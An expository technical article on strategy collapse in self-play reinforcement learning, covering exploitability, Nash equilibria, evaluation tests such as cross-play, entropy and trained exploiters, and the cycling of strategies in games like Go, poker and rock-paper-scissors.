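# Strategy collapse in trained game-playing agents: causes and remedies

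## Games, self-play and exploitable strategies

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent won only by tricking KataGo into blunders, and it lost to human amateurs. An agent that learns by playing games can become very strong against its training opponents and still end up with a narrow way of playing that a new opponent can beat, that a new partner cannot work with, or that leaves every player worse off. Strategy collapse refers to any of these outcomes.

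### Games, policies and rewards

In game theory, a game is any situation in which two or more players choose actions and each receives a numerical reward that depends on all the players' choices. In Go, the reward might be +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, given once at the end. In other games, rewards arrive during play. An agent's total reward over one complete play is its return. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. In current systems, it is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent can observe and assigns a probability to each available action. A policy is deterministic if it puts all of its probability on one action, but it may also mix several.

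How much a player needs to randomize depends on what the players can see. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) defines a game of perfect information as one in which only one player moves at a time and everyone knows the current state and the full history of moves. Go and chess meet this definition. Poker doesn't, because the cards are private, and rock-paper-scissors doesn't, because both players move at once. A flawless Go player could always answer a given position with the same move and lose nothing by it. A poker player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting, so good poker play has to include some randomness. Repetition is therefore a warning sign in games like poker, but not in games like Go.

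Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as Go, two-player poker or rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward. In an example from the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

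### Learning by self-play

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error, without examples of correct play. Policy gradient methods do it by adjusting the weights of the policy network, written $\theta$. The agent plays an episode (a whole game, say), collects its return $G$, and takes a small step in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G\right]$$

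Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes, which the agent estimates from the games it has played. The term with the logarithm is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely. This term is multiplied by the return, so a return of +1 makes the action more probable and a return of -1 makes it less probable, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates. In this simplest version, known as REINFORCE, every action in the episode gets credit in proportion to the same return, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states. A bad move in a won game therefore becomes more likely along with the good ones, and only averaging over many games distinguishes them.

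The average in that formula runs over games against some opponent, and someone has to supply the opponent. Human experts are slow and expensive, and a fixed program stops being instructive once the agent can beat it. Self-play removes the difficulty by using copies of the agent itself, current or past, as its opponents or partners. The opposition is then always close to the learner's own strength, from the first random moves onward. When both sides share one policy, each game also supplies experience from both seats, and Albrecht and colleagues note that pooling it can make learning significantly faster. (They also record a looser use of "self-play", for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm, even if their policies differ.)

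Self-play trained TD-Gammon to champion level at backgammon in the 1990s, and Zhang and colleagues list Go, chess, poker and several video games among the later successes. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a policy that nobody can exploit, but the versions people actually run have no such guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) write in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that plain policy gradients in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in the two-player zero-sum games they study. The learning rule also rewards whatever beats the agent's current copy, so training does not penalise a weakness that the copy never attacks, even if a later opponent could exploit it.

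### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A policy has a weakness if some opponent could profit from it, and the natural opponent to consider is the one that would profit most. That opponent plays a best response, which is a policy that scores as high as possible against the original. If a player always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. A policy can have more than one best response. If a player picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every reply earns an average of zero, so every reply is a best response.

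A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. The matching game above has three: both play A, both play B, or both toss a fair coin. Each player earns 10 in the first two but an average of only 5 in the third, even though neither can do better by changing policy alone.

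Equilibrium carries a much stronger guarantee in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose the game is also symmetric, so that both seats offer the same options and rewards. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives player 1 the same average reward, $v$. By symmetry, player 2 must also average $v$, and since the two rewards sum to zero, $v = 0$. Now suppose one player keeps to an equilibrium policy while the other plays any policy. By the definition of equilibrium, the other player cannot raise its average above zero, so the first player cannot average less than zero. The first player can lose any single game, but over many games it at least breaks even on average against every possible opponent.

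Many games favour one seat, so an equilibrium policy can lose on average when it plays from the other. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of noughts and crosses in which players do not see each other's moves, Rudolph and colleagues calculate that the first player averages about 0.67 at equilibrium, so the second player loses on average even with perfect play. If the players take each seat equally often, the advantage cancels and the equilibrium policy again at least ties on average.

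The argument fails outside zero-sum games because it assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss. In the matching game, an agent that always plays A forms a perfect equilibrium with a partner who does the same, but it scores nothing with a partner who always plays B.

Avoiding losses on average is also a modest goal. The uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors averages zero against a champion, but it also averages zero against an opponent who only plays rock, when playing paper would win every round. An agent built to punish weak opponents would do better there but would become predictable itself. This tradeoff seems less severe in complicated games. Rudolph and colleagues observe that policies close to equilibrium tend to win reliably in practice, presumably because most opponents in a hard game make mistakes even when the agent doesn't try to induce them.

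### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies falls short of that guarantee. Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's average return when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$. In a two-player zero-sum game,

$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

The first term is what player 1 earns by playing a best response to player 2's policy. The second is what player 1 earns with their current policy when player 2 plays a best response to it. Half the difference is the average return of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time.

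The formula above is also the average of two gains over the equilibrium value $v$: a best response gains $\max J - v$ against $\pi_2$ and $v - \min J$ against $\pi_1$. Because $v$ cancels in the average, the formula doesn't require knowing the value of the game. Neither gain can be negative, so exploitability is zero only when both are zero, which happens exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on self-play in large games, describes the same quantity as the players' mean incentive to deviate.

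In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win counts +1, a loss -1 and a draw 0, and both seats use the same policy, as in self-play. The policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages -0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the first term of the formula is 0.25. The second term is -0.25, since player 1 loses whatever the best response wins, so the exploitability is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. The same steps give the other rows.

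| Policy | Opponent's average with rock | With paper | With scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0 | 0.25 | -0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any deterministic policy, such as always playing rock, is as exploitable as a policy can be in this game. This matters when choosing a learning method because some algorithms can only represent deterministic policies, so they cannot learn the policy in the bottom row. Policy gradient methods can represent it but will not necessarily find it.

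The formula scores a pair of policies, so the result does not show how much each player contributes. If player 1 always plays rock and player 2 plays uniformly, the score is 0.5, all of it due to player 1. An exact calculation also needs a true best response, which is infeasible to compute in a game the size of Go, with roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. In such games, an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat one particular policy, provides a lower bound on that policy's exploitability.

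A program can be strong against nearly everyone and still be exploitable, losing to the one opponent that has found a flaw in its strategy. KataGo is that strong, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) illustrates. The article reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, played with a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo 2-1 in July 2026, and afterwards would not say that he could do so consistently.

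### What counts as strategy collapse

Strategy collapse occurs when training ends in a narrow range of play that is exploitable, fails with new partners, or leaves all players worse off. A policy that always makes the same move because the position has only one good move is narrow but sound, so it has not collapsed. Narrow play can also be weak. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports that language models played tic-tac-toe variants with very little variety and played them badly. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) uses "collapse" more narrowly, for what happens when an experimenter takes away one player's choices in the middle of training and the other side learns to punish the moves that remain.

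The formula above describes exploitable play, a form of strategy collapse specific to zero-sum games. The always-rock player and KataGo are examples at opposite extremes of difficulty.

In games where players need to coordinate, agents can fail with new partners. Suppose that two pairs of agents learn the matching game separately, and one pair settles on A while the other settles on B. Each pair scores a perfect 10, but if they exchange partners, everyone scores zero. The choice of A or B is a convention, an arbitrary shared habit that works only if all partners follow it. Real agents fail in much the same way. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that cooperative agents may be unable to work even with agents trained by the same algorithm from a different random seed. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*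 (2026) reports that in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own, policies that score well together fail with separately trained partners.

Strategy collapse can lock all agents into a poor outcome even when a better equilibrium is available. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter earns 3. Early in training, both agents act more or less at random. Against a partner who picks each option half the time, hunting stag earns an average of 2 and hunting hare earns 2.5, so each agent shifts towards hares. This shift makes hunting stag even less worthwhile for the other agent, and both can end up earning 2 instead of 4.

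No player in that last outcome could gain by changing policy alone, and the same is true of each matched pair in the coordination example. A test that checks only for profitable deviations would pass all of these outcomes. Low exploitability is good evidence of sound play in a two-player zero-sum game, but very little evidence of it when an agent has to cooperate.

Researchers explain these failures in three ways, and their explanation largely determines the remedy they try. Those who see a training problem blame the learning dynamics and typically add regularisation, a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy or keeps its choices spread out. Those who see a cooperation problem blame badly aligned or uncoordinated incentives and often train each agent with a varied population of partners. Those who see a security problem blame a weakness that an attacker can find and usually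 turn to adversarial training, which adds the attacker's games or positions to the agent's own practice. One failure can fit more than one explanation. KataGo's defeat looks like a security problem, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) rules out the type of neural network as the cause and names self-play training as a likely remaining candidate.

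## Measuring whether an agent has collapsed

The metrics that a training run displays by default are poor at revealing collapse. The usual one is the agent's win rate against itself. In a symmetric game, two copies of one policy have the same chance of winning, so the win rate stays even whether the policy is perfect or, in rock-paper-scissors, always plays rock. If the two sides are separate networks trained together, the win rate shows which one is ahead, but both may still play badly.

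Many researchers also track a rating. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a single number $R$ and predicts that player A beats player B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each game, the winner's Elo rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win probability of about 64%. Because each player has only one number, the ratings can only place players in a line. As *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) points out, they cannot represent a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For example, if three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three end up with about the same rating, so the formula gives each player a roughly 50% chance of winning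 every game, even though every result is certain.

Ratings also depend on which other agents are in the pool. If a second rock player joins those three, the paper player's rating goes up and the scissors player's goes down, although no policy has changed. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same effect with trained agents, whose ratings varied significantly with the set of agents under evaluation.

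Better tests exist, and it makes sense to run the cheap ones first.

| Test | What a bad result means | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside opponents | The agent has lost, or never had, general skill | Weaknesses those opponents don't attack |
| Past checkpoints | Training is forgetting or cycling | Weaknesses no checkpoint ever attacked |
| Cross-play | Skill depends on familiar partners or opponents | Habits that all the training runs share |
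| Policy entropy | Play has become narrow | Whether the play is any good |
| Exact exploitability | A worst-case opponent wins by this much | Nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, but it is infeasible in the largest games |
| Trained exploiter | The agent has at least this much weakness | Anything the exploiter failed to find |

All six measures can miss a poor outcome that every player shares, such as two agents that always hunt hare in the stag hunt. Detecting this requires comparing their score with what they could have earned together.

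### Fixed outside opponents

An outside opponent is one that did not learn alongside the agent, such as a random player, a scripted program or somebody else's published agent. Since it never changes, any change in the score against it comes from the agent.

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a collapse that only this kind of test revealed. Two agents, Pink and Green, move simultaneously on a 10 × 10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. At each step an agent either moves one square or locks its current tile so that the opponent can never repaint it. Whoever owns more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained both agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Pink and Green had separate networks, so this was self-play only in the loose sense that both were trained with the same algorithm.

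After 84,000 episodes, the first version won just 26.8% of its games against an opponent that picked actions uniformly at random. Singh found five faults in the implementation:

- **No reward for winning.** The agents earned rewards for tiles and locks but nothing for the result. Singh added +1 for a win and -1 for a loss.
- **Runaway lock bonus.** At every step, the code paid 0.05 for each tile locked so far. Five locks at step 50 would therefore bring in 50 points over the rest of the game, against 0.1 for painting a tile. Singh replaced this with a single payment of 0.5 per new lock.
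- **Poor credit for early moves.** Rewards shrank by 1% for each step of delay, so a reward at the last step counted for only $0.99^{249} \approx 0.08$ of its value at the first. Singh switched to generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which judges an action largely by how it changes a learned prediction of future reward.
- **Inputs on different scales.** Board positions from 0 to 9 sat beside a step counter that ran to 250. Singh rescaled everything to between 0 and 1.
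- **Wrong winner.** The code declared the winner by total reward, which the lock bonus had distorted, instead of counting tiles.

Singh's explanation of the third repair is doubtful. The learned prediction discounts the future by the same 1% per step, so the end of the game still counts for little at the start. GAE more likely helped by making the learning signal less noisy.

With all five faults repaired, Pink won 73.5% of games against the random player at episode 8,000. By episode 12,000, its win rate had fallen to 21.6%, lower than that of the broken first version. Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50% throughout, so the usual monitoring did not reveal the decline. Singh calls this competitive overfitting, in which each agent adapts to the other's habits and loses the ability to play anyone else. The remedy was opponent mixing, in which a random player replaced Green in 20% of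 episodes. Ten training runs with mixing averaged a 77.1% win rate against the random player, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

The collapsed pair can't be a Nash equilibrium in the game of winning and losing, although Singh describes it as one between two specialised policies. An equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game at least breaks even on average against every opponent, but Pink lost more than three-quarters of its games against a random player. If a win counts +1 and a loss -1, the random player averaged about 0.55 a game against Pink, and a best response would earn at least as much.

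The claim could still be true of the rewards the agents trained on, which are not zero-sum. An agent earns 0.5 for a lock and 0.1 for painting an unclaimed tile, and neither immediately reduces the opponent's reward. In such a game, an equilibrium policy has no guaranteed level of performance against unfamiliar opponents. But Singh did not test whether either agent could earn more by changing only its own policy, and an even win rate is just as consistent with two agents that keep adapting to each other without settling on a strategy.

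The evidence for the remedy is also weaker than the averages suggest. The collapse to 21.6% comes from one training run. Singh's significance test compares the ten mixed runs with that figure as if it were a constant, although another run without mixing might have produced a different result. The random player also became a training opponent once mixing began, so the 77.1% measures skill against a player the agents had trained against. A scripted opponent that never appeared in training would have better tested whether they had regained general skill.

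Singh then removed the repairs one at a time, with a single run for each. Without GAE, the agent won 9.6% of games against the random player, and without input scaling it won 12.6%. Both are far below the worst of the ten full runs, so those two repairs probably matter. Without the reward for winning, the agent won 87.1%, which is above the ten-run average but below the 93.9% that the full version reached from the same random seed. One run isn't enough to tell whether that reward helps. In the run without input scaling, Pink's recent win rate against Green rose to 97–100%, but Pink still lost heavily to the random player.

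A competent agent should beat a random player nearly every time, so failing to do so suggests a problem, but succeeding is no evidence that the agent can beat a good player. Testing against several outside opponents with different styles is more informative than testing against one.

### Past checkpoints and cross-play

*ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, offers a good way to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training. It freezes the checkpoints, plays each one against the same fixed pool of opponents, and reports the win rates in a matrix with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each opponent. It also fits an Elo-style curve, but treats the curve as a summary of the matrix and interprets only large, persistent gaps.

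If the pool includes the agent's own earlier versions, steady improvement appears as later checkpoints beating all earlier ones. In cycling, training moves from a strategy to its counter and back again, so later checkpoints lose to some earlier ones. Suppose successive checkpoints play rock, paper, scissors and then rock again. Each one beats its immediate predecessor, so a researcher who compares only neighbouring checkpoints would see unbroken progress. But scissors loses to the first rock, and the second rock loses to paper. The pool therefore has to include checkpoints from much earlier in training. Even then, all the checkpoints share one training history, so a weakness that none of them learned to attack will not appear in the matrix.

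In cross-play, the researcher trains several agents separately, usually from different random seeds, and pairs each with partners or opponents from the other runs, with which it shares no history. The drop in an agent's score between its own partners and the new ones, such as the fall from 10 to 0 in the matching game, measures how much of its success depended on a private convention. The score with the original partners is also needed, because pairs that fail everywhere show no drop. Runs of the same algorithm may also pick up the same habits, so that their agents cooperate well with each other but still fail with people.

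### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. For action probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in a given situation, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a policy is zero when the policy always makes the same choice and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ actions are equally likely. Most training software automatically records entropy averaged over the situations the agent meets. A sharp fall is a common first sign that play is narrowing, but entropy does not measure whether an opponent can exploit the agent, which is a separate property.

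The policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.585. Yet an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 per game against it. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can make the same move every time it reaches a given position, which gives it zero entropy, and no opponent can do better than draw.

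More entropy can make a policy worse. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving paper counts double. Scissors wins 2 against paper and loses only 1 to rock, so it averages (2 - 1) / 3, or about 0.33 a round, against a uniformly random player. The equilibrium plays paper less often than rock or scissors, so it has lower entropy than uniformly random play.

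| Game and policy | Entropy (bits) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors: always rock | 0 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors: half rock, a quarter each of the others | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Rock-paper-scissors: one third each | 1.585 | 0 |
| Paper counts double: one third each | 1.585 | 0.33 |
| Paper counts double: rock 2/5, paper 1/5, scissors 2/5 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe: perfect play, always the same move | 0 | 0 |

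A game with hidden information does not always require a random strategy. In Hex, the players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite edges. In Dark Hex, neither player sees the other's stones. On a 3 × 3 board, Rudolph and colleagues give a deterministic strategy that wins every game for the first player. The player tries cells in a listed order, moving on to the next whenever one turns out to be occupied. This policy has zero entropy, and an opponent who knows it in full still loses.

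Entropy also fell in Singh's ten mixed runs, which recovered, as the agents moved away from random play and learned what worked. A drop in entropy is a reason to run the other tests, particularly in a game like poker, but it isn't enough to tell learning from collapse.

### Exact exploitability

An agent's average loss to strong opponents does not measure its worst-case loss. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent on Leduc, a very small poker game, and matched it against a policy close to equilibrium. That policy, which is not designed to exploit mistakes, won an average of 0.72 a game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player that acted at random.

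In a small enough game, a computer can find the best response exactly. The calculation represents player 1's policy as a list $x$ of probabilities, one for each sequence of actions that player 1 might take, and player 2's policy as a similar list $y$. The average return is then

$$J = x^\top A y$$

where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs, weighted by the chance events such as dice rolls. Once player 2's policy is fixed, $Ay$ gives the worth of each of player 1's sequences. The program works backwards from player 1's last decisions and keeps the best action at each information state, meaning each distinct set of things the player could have observed so far. It repeats the process for the other seat and puts both results into the exploitability formula.

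In 2011, researchers computed exact exploitability for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and roughly $10^{14}$ decision points, though Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible at that size. Few publicly available programs could do this for large games, so papers on new learning algorithms mostly reported exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a software package that handles five games with millions of information states, and used it to compare algorithms over 7,000 training runs. The lists $x$ and $y$ take up roughly a thousandth of the space of the full game tree, and the program generates $A$ piece by piece instead of storing it. The standard library, OpenSpiel, ran out of memory on all five games on the same 24-core machine with 256 GB of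 memory.

| Game | Information states (millions) | First player's average at equilibrium | Time to compute best responses (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 15.7 | 0.02 | 11 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.67 | 27 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.55 | 27 |
| 3 × 3 Dark Hex | 6.1 | 1.00 | 47 |
| 3 × 3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.38 | 47 |

In the abrupt versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again. Four of the five games are closely related, so doing well on all of them doesn't necessarily show that a method works on very different games.

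Papers also report the result on two scales. NashConv, which Holeček and Lisý use, adds the gains from the two seats, while exploitability averages them. A NashConv of 0.5 equals an exploitability of 0.25, so a comparison between two papers can be off by a factor of two if they use different scales.

Exact exploitability is a limited measure in games like chess, where a perfect opponent can punish a single mistake with certainty. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can beat the agent.

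### Trained exploiters

In larger games, researchers usually train an exploiter instead. They freeze the agent under test so that it becomes a fixed part of the environment, which gives the exploiter an ordinary single-player learning problem. The exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win, because by definition no policy scores higher than a best response. If the exploiter wins, the agent has a weakness at least as large as those winnings. A failed exploiter doesn't rule out a weakness, since a different exploiter or more training might find one.

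Timbers and colleagues measured how much of an agent's true exploitability a trained exploiter can find. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it can consult the frozen agent's policy during the search. In Leduc and a small version of Liar's Dice, it recovered between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a simplified no-limit poker game, it recovered 99% against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls, even though always calling is a simple strategy.

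In their chess experiment, the exploiter beat an early checkpoint of the agent, saved after 50,000 batches of training data, but could not beat any from 100,000 batches onwards. The researchers think it never won a game by chance and so had no reward to learn from. The later agent almost certainly still had weaknesses, because it could beat the chess program Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level.

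Poker provides an older, starker example of how much the choice of exploiter matters. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built a simple exploiter that looks one action ahead and assumes nobody will bet after that. They measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. The top three programs in that year's computer poker competition had finished within 24 of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones, and all four were exploitable for more than 3,180, whereas a program that folds every hand loses 750.

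They also tested a program that distinguished every card combination but planned for only a few bet sizes. When the exploiter was limited to the same bet sizes, it lost 536, which made the program look safe, but an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. When the exploiter could choose among 56 sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403. More options did not always help. Against the competition's runner-up, an exploiter with all 56 sizes won 3,763 if it waited until the third round to use them but 763 if it used them from the first, because it tended to bet big too early.

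A report of low exploitability needs to include the exploiter's training budget, algorithm, available actions and access to the agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Exploiters won about 1.0 a round against an early checkpoint and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent probably became harder to exploit, but its remaining weaknesses may also just take longer to find. Training the exploiters with several different budgets would help to separate these explanations. If their winnings are still rising when training stops, the budget was too small.

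*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reports more of what a reader needs. The researchers trained three exploiters with different learning methods, checked that each improved by less than 1% over its last 50 iterations, and reported the highest score as a lower bound. The other two scores were within 6% of it, which is reassuring, but all three exploiters could have missed the same weakness. These precautions take a lot of computation in a large game. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day in their chess and Go experiments, and even in Leduc their method took about five million times as long as the exact calculation.

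*FightLadder* (2024) reports both ratings and exploiter results for agents that play the video game Street Fighter II. The researchers trained agents with five methods, took the highest-rated agent from each, froze it, and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They used the same exploiter and settings every time, and recommend doing so in any comparison between methods. Each pair of numbers below is for agents that play on the left and right of the screen.

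| Training method | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The last three methods train against a stored pool of opponents. On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the agent in the first row, so the Elo formula predicts it would win 97% of their games. The exploiter beat both agents almost every time, whereas it would have won only about 50% of its games against an unexploitable agent.

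The researchers also played against the agents. The agents defended sensibly when a person attacked, but people could beat them fairly consistently by crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moments.

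## Why self-play narrows an agent's play

Self-play can narrow an agent's play for several reasons, each needing a different remedy, even when the code has none of the faults Singh found. The agent may cycle through strategies that each counter the last, lose skills it no longer practises, or stop trying actions that would now work. It may also lack the actions it needs.

### Cycling

If each round of training replaces the agent with a best response to its latest version, training can loop endlessly, as in the rock, paper, scissors example from the previous section. In that loop, each version beats the one before it, but exploitability never falls.

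Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace this failure to an assumption behind self-play: that an agent which beats its latest version has also improved against all the earlier ones. They prove that the payoffs of any symmetric two-player zero-sum game split into a part that ranks the players and a part that cycles. Write $\phi(i,j)$ for player $i$'s result against player $j$, such as its win probability minus one half. With $n$ players,

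$$\phi(i,j) = r_i - r_j + c(i,j), \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi(i,j)$$

Here $r_i$ is player $i$'s average result, and $c(i,j)$ is the part of the result between $i$ and $j$ that the difference in their averages doesn't explain. If $c$ is zero everywhere, the player with the highest $r$ is the best reply to every opponent, so self-play can only raise an agent's average result. But if $c$ is large, the best reply depends on the opponent.

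A real example comes from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, who looked at three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning (V below), a version with a policy network, which proposes moves (P), and an older program called Zen. V beat P in 70% of games, P beat Zen in all of them, and Zen beat V in 60%. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives this matrix:

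| Player | Against V | Against P | Against Zen | Average ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0.2 | -0.1 | 0.033 |
| P | -0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Zen | 0.1 | -0.5 | 0 | -0.133 |

Based on the averages alone, V should score 0.033 - 0.100 = -0.067 against P, a narrow loss. It actually scores 0.2, so the cyclic part is 0.267. The same subtraction also gives 0.267 for P against Zen and for Zen against V. These cyclic parts form a game of rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs, and they make up 71% of the sum of the squared results. Elo ratings, which keep only the ranking part, gave P a 59% chance of beating V.

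A cyclic part above zero does not prove that a loop exists. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the players form a perfect ranking, but the formula still gives a cyclic part of 0.033 because A's lead over C is smaller than the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo scores also fail to recover the ranking in some simple games of this kind. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives rare cases in which a related method splits a fully ranked game into cyclic parts only. It is safer to look directly for loops in who beats whom.

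Gradient learning takes small steps instead of jumping to a best response, but it can still cycle. In the disc game, a purely cyclic example from Balduzzi and colleagues' 2019 paper, each agent is a point $(v_1, v_2)$ inside a circle and scores $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$ against an agent at $(w_1, w_2)$. The equilibrium is the centre, which ties with every opponent. In self-play, the gradient at $(v_1, v_2)$ is $(v_2, -v_1)$, which is perpendicular to the line from the centre. A step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the agent around the centre and slightly outwards, multiplying its distance from the centre by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The most an opponent can win is proportional to that distance, so until the agent reaches the edge, it becomes more exploitable at every step even though it beats its previous version.

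Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, found this pattern in trained networks. Their agents played ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and could see the last three rounds. The researchers saved 100 checkpoints from each training run and played every pair against each other 30 times. Under ordinary self-play, each checkpoint beat its immediate predecessors but alternated between winning and losing against older ones. The paper reports only one run per method, and 30 matches give each win rate a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so the broad pattern across checkpoints is more trustworthy than any single win rate.

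### Whether stronger players cycle less

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in the games people play for enjoyment, cycling is most common among players of middling strength and rare among the very best and very worst. If height stands for strength and width for the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top. An agent that starts from random play would have to pass through the widest part, after which self-play should become more reliable.

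Part of their case is a proof that very long loops exist. In many games, both players can make a series of early moves that leave the result open. Each player can use those moves to signal an identity number, then look up which of the two should win, and the other loses on purpose. Strategies like these can produce any pattern of wins and losses, and in Go they form a loop at least $2^{1000}$ strategies long. But no sensible player uses them, so we can infer little from the proof about the loops that agents will encounter in training.

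The evidence about middling strength comes from simulation. For each of several small board games, the researchers created about 1,000 agents from search programs that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose. They computed the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, removed the agents that appeared in it, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups removed were largest at middling strength, which means that many styles counter one another at that level.

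The narrow bottom of the spinning top comes partly from including agents that try to lose. The StarCraft II data are even weaker evidence because they come from 900 agents in the training league of one system, AlphaStar, and the researchers acknowledge that the shape may reflect that league more than the game. Human games provide separate support. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same bulge in one billion online games, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). In the chess data, the bulge peaks at the rating where most players are, so having more players sampled there might account for some of it.

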